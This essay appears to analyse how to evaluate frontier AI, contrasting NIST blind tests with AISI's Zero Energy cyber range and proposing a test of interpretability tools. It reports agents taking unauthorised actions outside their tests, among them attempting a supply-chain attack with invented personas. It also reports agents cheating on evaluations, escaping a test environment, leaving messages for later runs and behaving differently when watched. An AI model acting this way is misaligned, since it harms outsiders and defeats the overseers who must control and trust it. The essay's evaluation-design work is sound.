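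Removing the planted route made the test more realistic but the score less informative. AISI no longer had a list of steps to count, so the main result was whether a model had reached the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored zero, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% a few months later. A partial score might have given some warning of this jump. Time and cost are useful measures once models start succeeding (GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time), but they can't show how close a failing model came to the goal.

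### A head start and no defenders

The models had an easier start than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's router settings meant that a model could disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much of the success depended on the error.

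AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have helped the models, which were trying to steal such a secret. The computers also lacked the latest security updates. More importantly, no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could stay hidden for 15 hours on a network with a competent security team.

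Some evidence suggests that evading detection is a separate skill in which newer models have improved less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular's tests differ from AISI's, but the results are a good reason not to assume that the jump on Zero Energy would carry over to a guarded network.

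Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and no human expert helped them when they got stuck. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the task AISI set, but the router error and the missing defenders mean the same models could do worse against a real company.

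The router error also points to a problem NIST did not have in GALE. A mistake in a reference translation could move a team's score slightly, but no translation system looked for such mistakes. A hacking agent looks for any weakness, including the testers' own errors. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. On a range with no planted route, the testers also have no intended solution to compare with the agent's, so somebody has to read the record of each run to find out what the agent did.

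### How much a model improves between tests

NIST has usually run its evaluations at longer intervals. GALE had a major test every year, and NIST's *Projects/Programs* lists a speaker recognition evaluation held every two years since 1996. But TrojAI's rounds were a few months apart in its first year.

Whether these intervals are too long depends on how quickly the technology improves. AISI estimates this from a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

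growth between tests = 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time in months)

A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time, down from eight months the previous November. AISI also calculated a doubling time for software tasks using results from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research company Lyptus estimated slower growth. The table applies the formula to all four estimates. Its first growth column covers the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy.

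| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 5 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.8 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4 months | 2.4 times | 8 times | 64 times |

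Even at the slowest of these rates, the length of tasks a model could handle would almost triple over a GALE-style year. On the speaker recognition calendar, it would grow at least eightfold. By contrast, BBN's error rate in Arabic speech recognition fell by less than a fifth in about two years. Error rates and time horizons aren't directly comparable, but a sponsor reading a year-old GALE score would have been much less misled than one reading a year-old score for a frontier model.

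Long-term targets would be even harder to set. DARPA fixed GALE's minimum targets for 60 months in advance. If a time horizon doubled every 4.7 months for that long, it would grow about 7,000-fold, from a 16-minute task to roughly a year of full-time work. An evaluator choosing a target now can't rely on the trend lasting five years, but can't safely assume it will stop either.

The estimates are uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and people have timed themselves on few of those. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's estimate to between 4.1 and 5 months, so it doesn't depend on a single result. A more serious problem is that the tasks are too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often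 that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore keeps the limit, which helps it compare models over time but understates what they can do.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a new test will last:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(length of hardest task ÷ longest task that models can now manage)

Suppose the best models can manage one-hour tasks and an evaluator plans a test whose hardest task takes eight hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models should reach the hardest task after three doublings, or about 14 months. If the test takes five months to build, it will be useful for only about nine months after it opens. AISI couldn't have made this calculation for Zero Energy with any confidence, because it can't say exactly how much harder the range is than The Last Ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test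 in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### Tests that wear out for other reasons

Tests can lose their value for reasons other than rapid progress. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

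NIST's practice of sequestering tests would have kept the problems out of training, and a trial like the one it ran on GALE's scoring might have caught many of the faulty checks. But neither precaution would have kept the problems difficult. Zero Energy was new when the Astra models first attempted it, so they can't have memorised a solution, and they still solved it at once.

Rebuilding a test with recent problems may make it useful again after models have mastered it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the drop may be because the new problems were harder, not because they were unfamiliar. Either way, the new version could again distinguish between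 strong models.

This approach works because people keep discovering new vulnerabilities, much as broadcasters kept producing new Arabic broadcasts for GALE. NIST could collect the vulnerabilities every few months and score all models on the latest set. This would measure only one part of an attack, though, and nobody publishes a steady supply of complete, well-defended company networks.

### Running a test and building the next one

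A defender of NIST could reply that its model doesn't require yearly tests. NIST's face recognition evaluation takes submissions continuously. Developers send in software when they have something new, NIST runs it on photographs it keeps private, and buyers can look up results for recent products.

This is a good answer to part of the problem. NIST could test frontier models in the same way, and AISI already comes close. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model, and published the results less than three weeks later. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow by only about 10% in three weeks. Evaluators therefore don't have to keep to a yearly calendar.

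A harder test takes much longer to build than to run. Running Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, but designing, building and securing the range had taken five months. Some news coverage contrasted those five months with the model's fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it, so it does not show that the model was hundreds of times faster than human hackers. It is more useful for an evaluator to compare how long a range takes to build with how long it stays difficult.

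Face recognition is easier in this respect because the hard cases already exist. Governments take poor photographs, people age, and security cameras record faces from awkward angles. NIST only has to obtain and label such pictures. A hardened network, by contrast, needs specialists to design every part and check that the parts work together. Five months is also far longer than the 30 days for which the US government may have a covered frontier model before its release, so testers need a suitable range ready before the model arrives.

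Evaluators could work on several ranges at once. If each takes five months to build and stays useful for two and a half, two teams working in turn could keep up. That would be expensive, and it would fail if the next range were as easy for the newest models as Zero Energy was. The teams would have to build ranges well beyond the abilities of current models, even if every model scored zero at first. Each range would also need intermediate goals so the teams could see progress before any model finished it.

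Making one network adjustable would cost less than building a new one for each harder test. AISI could run Zero Energy again with the router fixed and Credential Guard working, then add people or AI systems that respond to attacks. Each change would make the test harder. DARPA similarly raised GALE's standard after the first year. Evaluators would have to use the same defending team or system for every model, or they could not tell a better attacker from a worse defender.

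A range that every new model can beat is still useful for measuring cost. If the median cost of a successful attack falls from $429 to $168, more criminals can afford it. To track this cost, NIST could reuse an old range for every new model, as it did with the "progress" sets in its translation tests. The results would show how quickly such attacks are getting cheaper, though not what the best models can do against stronger defences.

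### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. By AISI's count, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

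In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of harm outside the test.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

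Some agents left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. This undermines the measurements as well as safety. In GALE, one team's software could not pass information to another's, so each score was separate evidence. If an agent succeeds with help from an earlier run, its success is weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

AISI's incident was one of several. In the same month, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and reached Hugging Face's servers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details.

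NIST already has a partial solution. It ran TrojAI's detectors on isolated machines, and it could test hacking agents on a network with no outside connection. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy. But real attackers can look things up and download tools, so isolation may make a model look less dangerous than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by copying common tools and documents onto the isolated network in advance.

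Clear instructions may help too, but testers can't rely on a model to stay within its task. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI described the model as good at respecting the boundaries of its task. But AISI found that, in simulations, it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If an agent went outside its task in only one run in 200, the chance of at least one lapse in 122 independent runs would still be 1 − 0.995^122, or 46%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so simulations are an imperfect guide to what they would do elsewhere.

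AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. By then AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. The pause was sensible, but two months is a long time when AISI estimates that the models' time horizon doubles in less than five months. An evaluator that prepares secure test environments before it needs them is less likely to have to choose between unsafe testing and no testing.

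## NIST's 2026 blind tests: where the old method still fits

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. AITE starts with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, and tests them on data their developers have not seen. NIST chose subjects such as plots from physics experiments, which offer a model nothing to exploit, whereas a hacking agent can exploit mistakes in a test network.

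NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST tells them how well leading models perform on that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. The data provider does part of a sponsor's job by deciding what is worth measuring, but nobody pays the developers to compete.

Anyone who accepts the rules and a participation agreement may enter, according to NIST's *FAQs*. The model has to work with NIST's programming interface. NIST protects models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret. The FAQs do not specify whether a company could keep a closed model on its own servers. A company that did so would see the test images as they arrived.

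Testing opened in August, and NIST takes models in order of arrival, much as it does in its face recognition tests. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST promises to post every submitted system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it, which should stop developers from publicising only their good results. It also promises to update its summary reports at least once a year. NIST began with three tests and hopes eventually to have hundreds, though it will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase.

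### Three tests and one example model

The first test concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Physicists tune them by adjusting voltages, which takes time and expert judgement. The model sees a small part of a measurement and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. An algorithm based on the physics produced the correct probabilities, and four experts checked them independently. NIST (2026) scores each image by squared error:

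error = [(difference for no dot)² + (difference for one dot)² + (difference for two dots)²] ÷ 3

In the genomics test, the model receives a picture of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, which are places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. It must classify the whole list as correct or faulty. The score is the average of the share of faulty lists it accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects. NIST (2026) chose difficult regions of the genome, so the score does not measure how often a model would be wrong across a whole genome.

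In the public-safety test, the model sees three frames from a scripted video and decides whether they show an emergency. NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. After adjustment, the formula becomes:

score = share of events missed + 1,980 × share of uneventful scenes that cause a false alarm

By mid-August NIST had published results for only one model, an unnamed open one from autumn 2025. The table compares the model's scores (lower is better), taken from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with what a model could score without looking at the pictures.

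| Test | Items | Example model (95% interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Genomics | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1 or 0.01, depending on the scale |

The example model did worse on both tasks than a model could do by giving the same answer every time. On quantum dots, such a model could give each answer a probability of one third. If the image certainly showed one dot, the model's error would be (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or 0.22, and it would be lower for less certain images. On genomics, such a model would have one error rate of 0% and another of 100%. NIST presumably ran the example model to try out the system, so its scores are poor evidence about what the best models of 2026 can do.

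The public-safety score is harder to interpret because the results page does not specify whether NIST adjusted it. The example model's 0.07 would be very good on the adjusted scale, where a model that never raises an alarm scores 1. On the original scale, never raising an alarm scores 0.01, so the example model would be almost seven times worse than a model that did nothing.

The weights are also debatable. A model that caught every emergency but raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 uneventful scenes would have an adjusted score of 1.98, about twice as bad as that of a model that never raised an alarm. Dispatchers watching hundreds of cameras would soon ignore a system that kept raising false alarms, but they might not accept missed emergencies as the price of fewer false alarms when lives are at stake. NIST published its formula, so an emergency service can check the weights and argue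 for different ones, but nobody outside government can do that with the threshold for covered frontier models.

### What blind data can and cannot do

Blind data protect a test against models trained on its questions. NIST created or collected the data for all three tests in April 2026, after the example model was released, so the model can't have memorised them. For newer models, the protection depends on NIST and its data providers keeping the data private.

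A neutral tester also helps. NVIDIA, for instance, evaluates Ising Calibration 1.5, its own model for interpreting quantum experiments. AITE could score such a model alongside its competitors on data that none of their developers had chosen.

But hiding the data does not correct a wrong label or a badly weighted formula, or make 641 images representative of every laboratory's equipment. NIST warns that scores on its few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Blind data are also little help against an attacker who adapts to the model, or a model that recognises a test and behaves differently, because both problems can arise even with questions nobody has seen before.

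These limits matter less for AITE's subjects, which satisfy most of the assumptions that made GALE work. Electrons, genomes and fires do not change their behaviour when models improve, though someone planning an attack might learn what a camera system misses, and a scripted video can't show that. Laboratories can supply thousands of images at a reasonable cost. The results are harmless to publish, although NIST eventually wants to accept controlled government data that outsiders may never see. And a formula can express a physicist's or a geneticist's aim fairly well.

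The old method fits least well on the pace of technology, because general-purpose models can improve a great deal in a few months. NIST plans to add harder tasks as they do. A test that becomes too easy is still much less of a problem here than in cybersecurity. Physicists can start using the models once every model reads a quantum-dot measurement correctly. In cybersecurity, even when every model can break into the hardest simulated network, evaluators still need to know what else the models can break into.

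### AI Forge: a DARPA programme without a common test

The US government already has a programme in which NIST could try this method on frontier safety. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability is the study of why models behave as they do, and control is the study of how to keep them within their operators' intentions. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output."

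DARPA launched the programme as AI Forge in June 2026. *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, based partly on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. University teams propose projects of up to a year. According to *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Projects in the first round were limited to $1.5 million each.

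The programme has started slowly. In August, *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first call for proposals had closed by the end of that month. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, DARPA has since published a second research agenda with nine challenges and a new subject, AI assurance.

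The published procedure does not mention an independent evaluator or a hidden test. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the awards. A governing council selects the teams, which demonstrate their results to the same council at the end of the year. CAISI could not easily serve as a neutral judge, because it is one of the programme's sponsors and helped guide the choice of challenges.

This is an odd arrangement for DARPA, which adopted common tests in the 1980s largely because sceptics distrusted demonstrations. In its report, the agency calls for rigorous benchmarks and treats better evaluation as a research problem, so it may add tests later. But a common test also needs several teams working on the same task, and most teams will have no competitors if DARPA spreads several awards over nine or 15 challenges.

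Some of the challenges would suit a blind test. DARPA wants models to recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help. NIST could give them unseen questions with known answers and compare their stated confidence with how often they were right, using much the same formula as for quantum dots. DARPA also wants tools that detect how a model's behaviour has changed between two versions. NIST could make pairs of versions with known differences, hide some of the pairs and score the tools on those.

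Other challenges don't fit the old method. Testing a defence against adaptive attackers requires attackers who can study it, and testing a sandbox, which confines an AI agent to a restricted environment, requires an agent that tries to get out. DARPA's report warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a static test and game it. Interpretability is more promising because NIST would score the interpretability tool, and the model being examined stays the same.

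### A blind test of interpretability tools

One goal of DARPA's first interpretability challenge is to help operators predict what a model will do. Suppose DARPA funded four universities to build tools for this, and NIST tested the tools on a model with public weights. The teams might have to predict whether the model will answer, refuse or ask a clarifying question when it gets a harmless but ambiguous request.

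A tool that had both the model and the request could cheat by running the model and watching what happened. It therefore has to produce its predictions without the model:

1. NIST collects 4,000 requests, runs the model 100 times on each and records how often it answers, refuses or asks a question. The teams receive 2,000 requests with the results, for practice. NIST keeps the other 2,000, half of them from a source that does not appear in the practice set.
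2. Each team submits its tool in a software container, as NIST required in TrojAI. NIST gives the tool a fixed amount of computing time to examine the model and produce a predictor, a small program that estimates how the model will respond. The predictor can be no larger than 1% of the model, so it can't contain a full copy.
3. NIST takes the model away and runs the predictor on the hidden requests. For each one, the predictor gives a probability for each of the three responses.
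4. NIST compares these probabilities with the recorded frequencies and calculates the squared error, as in the quantum-dot test.

If the model answered a request 70 times, refused it 20 times and asked a question 10 times, a prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% would have an error of (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.007. A prediction of one third for each response would have an error of about 0.069.

A low error would not prove that the tool had understood anything about the model's internal workings. An ordinary program can learn to predict refusals from past examples, much as a colleague can predict a manager's decisions without a brain scan. NIST would need to build a predictor of this kind as a baseline, with the same practice data, size limit and computing time, but no access to the weights. The main result would then be:

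gain from looking inside = 1 − (tool's error ÷ baseline's error)

If the baseline had an error of 0.04 and the tool 0.03, the gain would be 25%. A tool that only matched the baseline would have a gain of zero, however accurate it was.

This test would avoid the expense that limited TrojAI, because each test item is a request and the model's response determines the correct answer. At 500 tokens each and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 400,000 responses needed for the 4,000 requests would cost $1,000. People would still have to check that NIST had classified the responses correctly, which would probably cost more. NIST could publish the hidden requests after each round and repeat the test on a new model within weeks, although the teams might need longer to adapt their tools. NIST would have to test each tool on several models to find out whether it works on models in general.

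The weakest assumption is that the metric captures what the sponsor wants. DARPA would presumably care most about rare, harmful behaviour, and an average error gives it very little weight. Suppose the model reliably sabotages the user's code in response to one request in 1,000 and otherwise behaves normally. A predictor that always gives sabotage a 0% chance has an average error of 0.0007. Another predictor gives sabotage a 100% chance on the dangerous request and a 5% chance on every other request. Its average error is 0.0017, so the test would rank it below the first, which is useless for safety.

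NIST could reduce this problem by including many more dangerous cases and reporting misses and false alarms separately. But it would first have to find those cases, which is much of what the tools are for. Models with planted behaviours would supply them, but as in TrojAI, it would be uncertain whether success carries over to behaviours that nobody planted. A model might also behave differently because it recognises the requests as a test, so a predictor could be accurate on the test but wrong about ordinary use. Using requests from real conversations, with permission, would make this less likely.

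A correct prediction can also come with a wrong explanation. In 2021 NIST called its own work on measuring interpretability "nascent", and one of its draft principles was that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. NIST could test this by requiring each tool to name the parts of the model that cause refusals and predict what would happen without them. It could then disable those parts in one copy of the model and an equal number of randomly chosen parts in another. If refusals fell as predicted in the first copy and barely changed in the second, the explanation would deserve more confidence. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the model might take over from the disabled ones.

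The division that runs AITE would be a better choice than CAISI for such a test because it has no part in choosing AI Forge's projects. DARPA would have to fund several teams on this challenge. It could also let universities without an award submit tools, as it once let outsiders enter its speech and translation tests, and NIST could score these extra entries at little cost.
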